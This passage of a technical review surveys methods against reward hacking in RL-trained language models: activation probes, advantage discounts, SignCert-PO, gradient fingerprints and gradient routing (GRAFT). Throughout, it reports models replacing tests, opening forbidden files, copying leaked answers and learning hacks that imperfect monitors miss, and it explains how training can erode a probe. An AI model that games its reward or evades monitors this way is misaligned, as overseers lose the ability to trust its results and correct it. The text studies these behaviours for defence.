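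3. Average the differences within pairs, which gives $d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$.

They used the same method to extract directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. All three directions ranked all 20 of their held-out pairs correctly, so this check gave no reason to prefer one.

The directions gave different results once Wu and Tang applied them to responses from training. Scores along the shortcut direction rose with the hacking rate in both models, stayed flat in runs without the loophole, and were clearly higher for hacks than for other responses. Deception scores rose only slightly, and the scores for hacks overlapped heavily with those for honest responses. Evaluation awareness scores rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

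Wu and Tang infer that these models represent the hack more as opportunistic shortcut-taking than as deception. A simpler explanation is that the shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is what replacing the tests does, while the deception sentences describe hidden agendas, which replacing the tests need not involve.

### From score to advantage

During training, each response gets a score $s_i = h_i \cdot d$, where $h_i$ is its activation vector averaged over the same layers. (The paper says these activations come from the prompt's last token. They would then be identical for every response to a prompt, so the scores can differ only if the method reads them later.) The method standardises the scores within each GRPO group,

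$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\ 0.1)},$$

and discounts the reward of every response with an above-average score. Wu and Tang tested two discounts of strength $\alpha$:

$$\text{additive: } r_i' = r_i - \alpha z_i, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big), \qquad \text{if } z_i > 0.$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is the logistic function. Responses with $z_i \le 0$ keep their reward. GRPO then computes the group's mean, standard deviation and advantages from the discounted rewards. Despite its name, the method changes the reward used to compute the advantage, so it is a graded penalty rather than a form of screening.

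A hack with a reward of 3.5 and $z = 1$ has $\sigma(z) = 0.73$. The multiplicative discount reduces its reward to $3.5 \times (1 - 0.73) = 0.94$ when $\alpha = 1$, and to $3.5 \times (1 - 1.46) = -1.62$ when $\alpha = 2$. The main experiments use $\alpha = 2$, so every response with an above-average score loses at least its whole reward.

What matters for the update is whether the hack's discounted reward falls below the 0.5 that a wrong answer earns. Suppose a group contains only hacks and wrong answers, as it often will on a problem the model can't solve. If all the hacks share one score and all the wrong answers share a lower one, each hack gets the following weight:

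| Group | No discount | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 3 wrong | +1.73 | +1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 hacks, 2 wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 hacks, 1 wrong | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |

A partial discount makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the hack's advantage. In the first row, the discount with $\alpha = 1$ cuts the hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.53, but the other rewards are all 0.5, so the hack's advantage is still +1.73. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) describes the same effect when a reward combines correctness with a secondary goal such as brevity. If no response in the group is correct, GRPO gives a short answer the same advantage however little brevity counts toward the reward. The paper's fix also changes the reward rather than the advantages,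 by giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

Another weakness of the additive discount is that $z$ shrinks as hacks become more common in the group. Once hacks exceed about 31% of the group, they again earn more than wrong answers.

The results fit this arithmetic. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 84.0% of test problems with the multiplicative discount at $\alpha = 1$, 64.8% with the additive discount at $\alpha = 2$, and 24.9% with the multiplicative discount at $\alpha = 2$. Wu and Tang's explanation is that the multiplicative discount concentrates on high-reward responses, while the additive discount subtracts the same amount whatever the reward and so hurts honest responses as $\alpha$ grows.

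### Hacking and honest solving

Wu and Tang compared the method to a penalty based on a language model judge and to generation-time suppression, which removes the shortcut component from the activations while the model writes its training responses. They measured hacking with the loophole open and problem solving with it closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacking | Llama: solved |
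|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage Modification restored most of the solving ability lost to hacking. It also worked on two newer models, cutting hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. But hacking on 15% to 25% of problems is still a lot. Wong and colleagues' probe penalty kept hacking at 0% on a similar task, though with a probe trained on that exact hack. The results also lack error bars, and the comparison doesn't include screening.

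Responses that don't hack can lose reward too. Because $z$ compares a response only with its own group, some responses score above average even when none hack. With $\alpha = 2$, a correct solution at $z = 0.5$ gets a reward of −0.86, below that of a wrong answer. Wu and Tang tested for this harm by training without the loophole and found almost none, apparently because enough correct solutions kept their reward. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the discount and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way.

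The opposite error occurs in a group that contains only hacks. Hacks with below-average scores keep their full reward, so training favours those that look less like shortcuts, which may be how some hacking survives.

### Does training wear the signal out?

A direction extracted before training may no longer measure the same thing afterwards. Wu and Tang re-extracted the directions from models trained with and without the loophole, and found cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. But neither model had trained against the shortcut score, so this shows only that ordinary training barely changes the direction.

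Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, examined what happens when training does optimize against the internal score, which they subtract from the reward as Wu and Tang do. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should work, based on the optimal policy under a KL penalty. At that optimum, subtracting $m$ from a response's reward multiplies its odds against any other response by $e^{-m/\beta}$. If $m$ exactly equals the extra reward a response gets for an unwanted concept, the two cancel and the model has no incentive to learn the concept. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, subtracting 1 from the hack's reward lowers its probability at the optimum from 0.25 to 0.04 and raises that of a correct answer from 0.51 to 0.65. A real probe only approximates the right $m$, and the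 derivation assumes that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent.

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a version of Countdown in which the model reads the numbers from one file and must not open a second file containing the target. The prompt gives a range whose lowest number is always the target, so the model can learn to succeed without opening the second file. They scored each response by the highest projection of any of its tokens onto a hacking direction, standardised the scores within groups of 32 and subtracted them from the rewards. The penalty shrinks when rewards within the group barely differ. This protects honest responses once they all succeed, but it also removes the penalty if every response hacks successfully.

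Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and so did a penalty along a random direction. Penalties along the real directions nearly eliminated the hack, and the model ended up solving 96% to 98% of problems honestly. Removing every hack from the update prevented hacking in only one of three runs. The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had never trained on. The penalised models opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model. However, honest reward was easy to earn in Countdown, which by Wu and Tang's account makes hacking easier to suppress than on hard LeetCode problems.

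Whether the probe kept working depended on how its score entered the gradient. If $m(y)$ is the score of response $y$ and $s$ is the response's score vector, the average score changes along

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[m(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(y)\, s\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, m(y)\big].$$

The first term changes which responses the model writes. The second changes the activations behind a given response, so training can lower the score without changing the response. Advantage Modification leaves out the second term because it treats the score as a plain number in the reward.

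Fel and colleagues tried both versions. With the second term, the original probe's accuracy at detecting forbidden file access fell from 98% to 57% over 150 updates. In the other runs it stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information. These tests used responses written by the original model, so they wouldn't reveal a new kind of hack that the probe had never detected.

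A companion experiment on harmful answers gave similar results. The original probe initially ranked a harmful answer above a safe one 87% of the time. Including the second term lowered this to about 60% within 50 updates and, in a longer run, to 30%, which is worse than chance. Using the score only as a reward kept it at 84% or more, but the model could still exploit the score through the text it wrote. With extended training, even a reward calculated from a frozen copy of the model led to long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which counted as harmless.

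### Reading the reward model instead

When a reward model supplies the proxy reward, its activations can show which rewards are fragile. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) uses these activations to scale each response's advantage. Its method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the direction in which the update moves that response's probability.

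The last layer of a reward model turns an activation vector $h$ into a reward $w \cdot h + b$. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation, then $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average activation vector. The smallest change to $w$ that brings this advantage to zero has length $\Delta_j$, and SignCert-PO replaces $A_j$ with a reduced advantage:

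$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}, \qquad \tilde A_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big) A_j .$$

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but one lies at distance 1 from the group's average and the other at distance 3. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.6 and 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first advantage falls to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.3, so the update discourages the second response even though it received an above-average reward. The method sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of the advantages in each batch change sign. In one set of experiments, this fraction was 40%.

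In summarisation tests scored by a larger reward model, Pythia 1B trained with SignCert-PO beat human-written summaries 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO made almost no difference (66.0% against 66.9%), and a method that retrains the reward model did much better, at 78.3%. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very weak, true reward collapsed with or without their method.

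They also found that the signal lasts. Throughout training, responses with a larger $\Delta$ remained less likely to change sign when all the reward model's parameters were perturbed. The policy can't alter the reward model's activations for a given text, but it can still produce text that the reward model scores wrongly but with a large $\Delta$, and that text would keep most of its weight. The method also doesn't apply when a program sets the reward, since there is no last layer to perturb.

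### Gradient fingerprints

Some hacks are hard to see in the response. A model may copy an answer leaked in the prompt and then write reasoning that appears to derive it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for such hacks in the gradient that each response produces. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers that change the activations most, meaning those whose output has the lowest cosine similarity to the previous layer's.
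2. Attach a small adapter to each of these layers and compute the gradient of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the adapters' parameters. Apart from its sign, this is the response's score vector, restricted to the adapters.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients, and scale the result to length 1. This vector is the fingerprint.
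4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Have an expert label the 16 responses nearest each centre, and treat the cluster with more honest responses as the honest one.

A response's hack score depends on its squared distances to the hacking centre and the honest centre. If these squared distances are 0.6 and 1.0 respectively, the score is $e^{-0.6}/(e^{-0.6} + e^{-1.0}) = 0.60$. In the experiments, a strong language model replaced the expert and was not told what the loophole was.

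Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In maths and coding, the prompt contained a disguised hint to the answer, and a response counted as a hack if it failed once they replaced the hint with a wrong one. In the multiple-choice logic task, a response counted as a hack if it reached the right option through reasoning that GPT-5 judged faulty. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. The baselines were a language model that read the reasoning and TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the model can give the accepted answer.

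| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Language model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, steps 5 and 10 | 0.77, 0.76 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Code | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Logic | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

This is a relative improvement of more than 25% over the baselines. The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, which had 32 labelled examples at each checkpoint while the baselines had none. Gradients also worked better than activations. Clustering the activations from the same layers gave an F1 of 0.65 on maths at step 5, and a linear classifier trained on them with labels reached only 0.49. A direction in activation space that detects replaced tests or forbidden file access may therefore be of little use against a copied answer.

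Detection became less accurate once hacking was widespread. On maths, F1 fell to 0.67 at step 15 and 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it works poorly when one group is much larger than the other. On logic, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues computed and labelled new clusters at each checkpoint, so they didn't test whether clusters from an earlier checkpoint would remain valid as the model changed.

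They then used the fingerprints to choose data for rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model by supervised learning on a selected subset of its own responses. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled responses to the training problems, kept those with accepted answers, and used GRIFT to filter out likely hacks. This step selects training data and does not alter a policy gradient. The table shows accuracy, which for maths and code counts only answers that stayed correct when the hint was wrong.

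| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint where fine-tuning began | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on random accepted responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

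On maths, most of the gap between 5.7% and 37.1% comes from stopping early, since the checkpoint already reached 30.5%. The lead over TRACE is about nine of the 440 test problems. The evidence is clearer for code, where GRIFT was the only selection method that improved on the checkpoint.

These experiments did not put the fingerprints under optimisation pressure, because the model never received a lower reward for a suspicious fingerprint. Using fingerprints to weight responses in GRPO would create that pressure. It would also require new labels whenever the clusters moved, and a separate gradient for every response, whereas ordinary training needs only the weighted sum.

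## Routing flagged updates into parameters that are later removed

Screening discards everything that a flagged response could have taught the model. Gradient routing keeps the update but confines it to a set of parameters that the developers delete after training. The monitor affects where the model stores what it learns, but not the reward. This matters most when a monitor misses some kinds of hack. Screening and penalties both make training favour the kinds it misses, whereas under routing a flagged hack still receives the same reward as an unflagged one.

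### The original method

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, which multiplies parts of the gradient by masks that depend on the training example. A mask of 1 lets a region of the network learn from the example, and a mask of 0 stops it. The masks change the update without changing the network's output for that example. Turner (2024), in a talk on the same work also titled *Gradient Routing*, describes the strategy as letting an unwanted behaviour develop while controlling where it develops. After training, the developers remove the region where the behaviour developed.

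One of the original experiments is a small version of the imperfect monitor problem. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid, where it should reach the square with a diamond and avoid the square with a ghost. Each of these two squares is under oversight with a fixed probability, and the agent can tell whether it is. If the agent reaches a square without oversight, the training algorithm receives no information about which of the two it reached.

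The agent's network has two experts, one for each square the agent can reach, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Reaching either square earns a reward of 1. When the outcome of an episode is known, the episode updates only the matching expert and trains the gate to give that expert more weight. Episodes with unknown outcomes update the whole network. For testing, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the expert for the diamond square was active.

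With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%. One alternative penalised the agent for reaching a ghost under oversight. The agent learned to avoid those ghosts but walked to any nearby ghost that was not under oversight. Another trained only on episodes with a known outcome, and it failed to learn the best route to the diamond when oversight was below 40%. The comparison may somewhat overstate routing's advantage, because the penalised agent's true return was low late in training and stopping its training early might have narrowed the gap.

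### Absorption

If the developers can label some of the unwanted data, they could simply filter it out. The argument for routing it instead is that routing may also capture related data that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and they propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader class of examples.
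2. Those features are also active on related examples without labels, and improve the network's predictions on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the network has less need to learn the same features elsewhere.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained a language model while routing the token "California" to one dimension of its activations. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. In another, they tried to remove knowledge of trees and forests from a small model trained on children's stories. Whenever some of the stories on those topics lacked labels, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, at some cost to performance on other stories. An older design, in which the separate modules never work on the same example, showed no such effect. That fits the explanation, because a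 module can't absorb anything from examples on which it is inactive.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data escapes absorption in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. Labelled Spanish text updated only a small reserved part of the network. Some English text trained the network with that part switched off, and unlabelled text in either language updated the whole network. After training, they deleted the reserved part.

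Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need in its training data to predict Spanish as well as the network does, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the network trained on. In one run, the network trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every unlabelled example has its full effect. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

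Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the rest of the network, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English. This evidence is only suggestive, because the size of a gradient doesn't show what the network learns from it.

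The effect holds in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, labelled only half the training data of an 800-million-parameter model and tried to remove subjects such as virology. They measured the model's remaining ability in those subjects as the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same performance. That fraction was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

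These language model experiments don't show what would happen with reward hacking. In the tests with missing labels, the unlabelled examples were much like the labelled ones, but a monitor may miss an entire kind of hack. The models also learned from a fixed set of texts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own behaviour determines what it trains on next.

### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the technique to reinforcement learning of language models in October 2026. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size. The RETAIN adapter is meant to hold the intended skills, and the FORGET adapter the hacks.

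Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. If $x$ is the block's input, GRAFT changes its output from $\text{MLP}(x)$ to

$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),$$

where $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the RETAIN and FORGET adapters' own small MLPs. Both start with an output of zero, so they don't affect the model before training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each has 28.3 million parameters.

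LoRA adapters, which are more common, separated the behaviours less well than separate MLPs did. A LoRA adapter adds a low-rank matrix to one of the model's weight matrices, so two adapters on the same matrix $W$ change it to $W + \Delta_R + \Delta_F$. Only the sum of $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_F$ affects the output. Without the low-rank restriction, their gradients would therefore be identical on every unflagged response, and they would tend to learn the same things. Separate MLPs have their own internal activations, so their gradients can differ.

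Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample groups of responses to the target task with both adapters on.
2. Sample some responses to an anchor task with only the RETAIN adapter on.
3. Run the monitor on the target responses.
4. Compute the advantages, leaving flagged responses out of each group's mean but not out of its standard deviation.
5. Update the RETAIN adapter on the unflagged target responses and the anchor responses. Flagged responses have a mask of 0.
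6. Update the FORGET adapter on all the target responses, with a mask of 1 for unflagged responses and 2 for flagged ones.

After training, the developers remove the FORGET adapter and deploy the model with only the RETAIN adapter.

The group of four in the arithmetic example has rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 1 for a flagged hack and 0 for each of two failures. The mean of the three unflagged rewards is 1/3, and the standard deviation of all four is 0.5. Subtracting 1/3 from each reward and dividing by 0.5 gives the advantages below. The last two columns show the weights after masking.

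| Response | Reward | Advantage | Weight in RETAIN | Weight in FORGET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Hack (flagged) | 1 | +1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The weights in the RETAIN adapter are the same as under screening with flagged responses left out of the mean, so they sum to zero. Ward and colleagues found that the negative sum produced by the ordinary mean made the model less stable after the FORGET adapter was removed. Their rule has a drawback when most responses in a group are hacks. For example, if three of four responses are flagged, the remaining one is its own baseline and gets an advantage of zero, even if it is correct.

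Unlike under screening, the model that generates the responses includes the FORGET adapter, so it still learns the flagged hacks.

### Why the mask is 2

Setting one adapter's gradient to zero would by itself slow the learning of flagged hacks. Let $s_R$ and $s_F$ be the parts of a response's score vector that belong to the two adapters. Under SGD, an update on a response with advantage $A$ raises its own log-probability by an amount proportional to

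$$A\left(\|s_R\|^2 + \|s_F\|^2\right).$$

With masks of 0 and 2, this becomes $2A\|s_F\|^2$, which is the same if the two parts have equal length. Their lengths should be roughly equal at first, when the adapters have the same size and similar random starting values, but may become less equal as the adapters specialise.

Without the doubling, a flagged hack would become more likely at about half the speed of an unflagged one. Training would then favour hacks that the monitor misses, though less strongly than it does under screening.

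Adam would cancel much of the masks' effect without the correction described earlier. Suppose a FORGET parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 before masking and every response is flagged, so the mask doubles the gradient to 0.2. Ordinary Adam would take a step proportional to $0.2/0.2 = 1$, the same as without the mask. GRAFT computes the divisor from the unmasked gradient, so its step is proportional to $0.2/0.1 = 2$. In the RETAIN adapter, if masking halves a gradient of 0.1, the same correction gives $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ instead of 1.

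### Why the model needs anchor updates

The responses to the target task come from a model with both adapters on, but the deployed model has only the RETAIN adapter. Without further training, that adapter is not guaranteed to produce sensible output on its own. Cloud and colleagues describe this as distribution shift. When developers delete a component that governed the model's behaviour in some situations, another component takes over in those situations without having been trained for them.

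Anchor updates train the model in its deployment configuration, with the FORGET adapter off. Ideally, the anchor task resembles the target task but has no loophole. If it has one, reinforcement learning can teach the hack directly to the RETAIN adapter.

### Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code

In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code for 200 steps. They used LeetCode problems without a loophole as anchors, with 64 anchor responses for every 1,024 target responses. They ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each alternative with three. The model had first undergone supervised training on examples that included hacks, so it already hacked in 4.7% of its responses when reinforcement learning began. As in the penalty experiment described earlier, the monitor detected only trivial tests.

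The reward penalty had led to undetected hacks on about 26% of attempts, while GRAFT ended with a total hacking rate of 1.6%. Before the researchers removed the FORGET adapter, the model used detectable hacks on up to 38% of attempts, but undetectable hacks never became more common than at the start.

The model also got better at the task. In a loophole-free evaluation, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points above the starting model's according to the paper's text, but the appendix shows a 19-point gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%. Without any intervention, two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below the starting model's.

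Two of the comparisons help explain GRAFT's results. When both adapters learned from every response and the researchers deleted one afterwards, the solve rate was about the same, but the model still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts. Deleting half the new parameters without routing is therefore not enough to stop the hacking. Training only on the LeetCode anchors taught no hacking but improved arithmetic solving only slightly, so most of GRAFT's gain came from training on the target task.

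GRAFT also did better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to hack during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Preventative steering does something similar with a vector added to the activations. The researchers tuned the learning rate for GRAFT but not for inoculation prompting, so that comparison is slightly uneven.

GRAFT's lead also depends on how much of the training data is hackable. In a second version of the task, the loophole worked on only half the prompts, and the other prompts told the model it could not change the test. All the methods then reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking. The model could learn the honest task from the prompts without a loophole, even if it hacked on all the others.

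A developer could easily miss that the reward penalty failed. The penalised model hacked on 28% of attempts, counting every kind of hack, but of the models trained without GRAFT it looked best on the measures a developer would have, the proxy reward and the rate of flagged hacks.

The FORGET adapter sometimes affected other tasks too. The researchers tested the trained model on hackable versions of LeetCode and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They measured performance as the share of hidden tests passed on LeetCode and of problems solved on HumanEval.

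| Model | LeetCode: hacking | LeetCode: performance | HumanEval: hacking | HumanEval: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 28.7% | 1.4% | 60.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 39.6% | 27.2% | 8.7% | 67.0% |
| GRAFT, FORGET removed | 9.9% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 68.9% |

On LeetCode, most of the extra hacks were of a kind impossible in Countdown-Code. The FORGET adapter had therefore learned something broader than the particular hacks the monitor flagged, and removing it brought hacking back to roughly the original level. The transfer was fragile, though, as the extra hacking appeared in only one of five other tested prompt formats that differed more from the training prompts.

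### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues then tested GRAFT on a wider range of simple tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. The six tasks included adding numbers, sorting lists and answering questions about cities. In four of them, the hack was to earn extra reward by including certain words, such as flattery. Each hack worked on only half the prompts, and each monitor detected some forms of the hack but not others. The researchers ran three seeds in each environment.

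The anchors were different here because tasks suited to such a weak model were hard to find. The researchers used the target environment itself, with the FORGET adapter off and a reward penalty for flagged responses. One fifth of all responses were anchors. This version therefore combines routing with a penalty and puts some pressure on the RETAIN adapter to avoid detection.

Penalties and screening nearly eliminated detectable hacks, but the models continued to hack in undetectable ways at high rates. GRAFT reduced both kinds of hacking more than any other method. The model trained with GRAFT performed the intended tasks better on average than before training, but often worse than a model trained with penalties.

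GRAFT also tolerated monitors that missed hacks at random. The researchers reduced the share of detectable hacks that each monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every rate, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty did. In many environments, hacking stayed well below the level without intervention even when the monitor flagged only 10% of detectable hacks.

Ward and colleagues swapped the forms of hack that the monitor could and could not detect in three environments. GRAFT still largely prevented hacking in two of them, but in the addition environment the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. They suggest that GRAFT still works after the swap when a substantial share of hacks remains detectable.

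The share of hacks that the monitor misses at the start of training is a poor guide to whether GRAFT will work. In an environment with questions about household objects, the monitor missed 80% of the untrained model's hacks, yet GRAFT succeeded. Success probably depends on which hacks become common during training, and that is hard to know in advance.

The researchers designed these environments to make penalties fail. They adjusted the rules for hacking and detection until ordinary training produced mostly detectable hacks and penalties led to undetectable ones, but they did not adjust the rules to suit GRAFT. The results show that routing can work where penalties fail, but not how often such situations arise in practice.

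### Supervised training on coding agents

The third experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of more capable models working through multi-turn coding tasks in a terminal. Half of the records contained hacks and half were honest solutions. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacks, so 40% of all the records were unlabelled hacks.

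Labelled hacks updated only the FORGET adapter, and almost all the other records updated both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabelled records served as anchors, even though some contained hacks. Hacks among the anchors are less dangerous in supervised training because the data are fixed, so a hack the model learns can't become more common in later batches.

The researchers tested each model on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, both with and without a prompt that told it to look for exploits. With the prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks. The untrained model hacked on about 30%, as did a model trained only on the honest records. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also produced as many correct solutions as the model trained only on the honest records.

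Surprisingly, GRAFT led to less hacking than training on data with no hacks. The RETAIN adapter may have learned to counteract the FORGET adapter, though the researchers did not test this. The labelled hacks would push the FORGET adapter strongly towards hacking, and the honest records would then push both adapters back. Removing the FORGET adapter would leave the RETAIN adapter's push against hacking unopposed. Hacking less isn't necessarily desirable here, since the model was ignoring an explicit instruction. Ward and colleagues present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can strongly reduce a tendency.

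Without the elicitation prompt, GRAFT has no clear advantage. Its hacking rate was among the lowest, but nearly every other method was also below about 5%. The exceptions were ordinary training and training with only the labelled hacks removed. The model with two adapters and no routing was also below 5%, and solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model. The uncertainty is large because each method had only one training run and there were only 99 test tasks. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that routing changes how the model responds to an instruction to hack, but little evidence that it helps in ordinary use.

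### Why missed hacks might not survive

Hacks that the monitor misses update both adapters at full weight, so GRAFT's routing doesn't explain why the RETAIN adapter would not learn them. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations, which could all be true.

**Pre-empted exploration.** The model may rarely try undetectable hacks because it already earns full reward from detectable ones and would gain nothing by switching. When two responses earn equal reward, ordinary training also tends to make the more common one even more common. This explanation fits the Countdown-Code results well: another kind of hack took over when a penalty made detectable hacks unrewarding, but no other kind spread under GRAFT, where detectable hacks still earned reward. It would also explain why the mask of 2 matters, since learning flagged hacks more slowly would give the model more opportunity to learn the others.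 But it can't explain the supervised experiment, where the model doesn't choose its training data, or the toy environments where the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

**Inoculation.** The FORGET adapter may make undetected hacks likely too, so the RETAIN adapter has less to learn from them. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its raw score (the input to the softmax) is one minus the token's probability. So if the FORGET adapter raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, this part of the gradient falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

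Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) rely on the same effect in *Inoculation Adapters*. They train one adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on data that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour. Attaching the first adapter lowered the initial error on the mixed data, as the explanation predicts. They discard the first adapter after training the second. The LeetCode results are some indirect evidence that inoculation occurs in GRAFT, because the FORGET adapter encouraged a kind of hack that was absent from its training.

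However, inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues tested this method in their supervised experiment, training the first adapter on the labelled hacks, and GRAFT did better. The main difference is that GRAFT trains both adapters together, but they ran each method only once, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

An update on an undetected hack may mostly strengthen features that already exist in the FORGET adapter, an effect called absorption. Absorption would change how the update divides between the adapters, whereas inoculation would shrink the whole update. The best evidence for absorption comes from the gradient measurements in the English and Spanish models. In exploratory tests on toy environments, Ward and colleagues did not find a similarly strong separation between the adapters' gradients, and they describe their own evidence for absorption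 as weak.

When GRAFT will fail depends on which explanation matters most. If pre-empted exploration is the main reason it works, an undetected hack that earns more reward than the detected ones should still spread, because the model would gain by switching to it. If inoculation or absorption matters more, GRAFT is more likely to fail on a hack that has little in common with the detected ones. None of the experiments isolates these cases.

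### Where routing fails

Removing the FORGET adapter can also remove useful skills. Honest responses update both adapters, so each may hold part of what the model learns about the task. In four of the five additional prompt formats in the LeetCode and HumanEval tests, removing the FORGET adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, even though the adapter had not been causing any noticeable hacking in those formats. Letting honest responses update only the RETAIN adapter would avoid this, but unflagged hacks would then update only the RETAIN adapter too.

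Training can also reach a point where the model only hacks. The researchers made a harder version of the sorting environment by removing an instruction that appeared only on prompts where the hack didn't work. The model then attempted the hack on every prompt and no longer sorted any lists. The RETAIN adapter could not learn to sort because there were no honest solutions to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it made some honest attempts earn more reward than hacks. GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so it can't restore the missing honest attempts.

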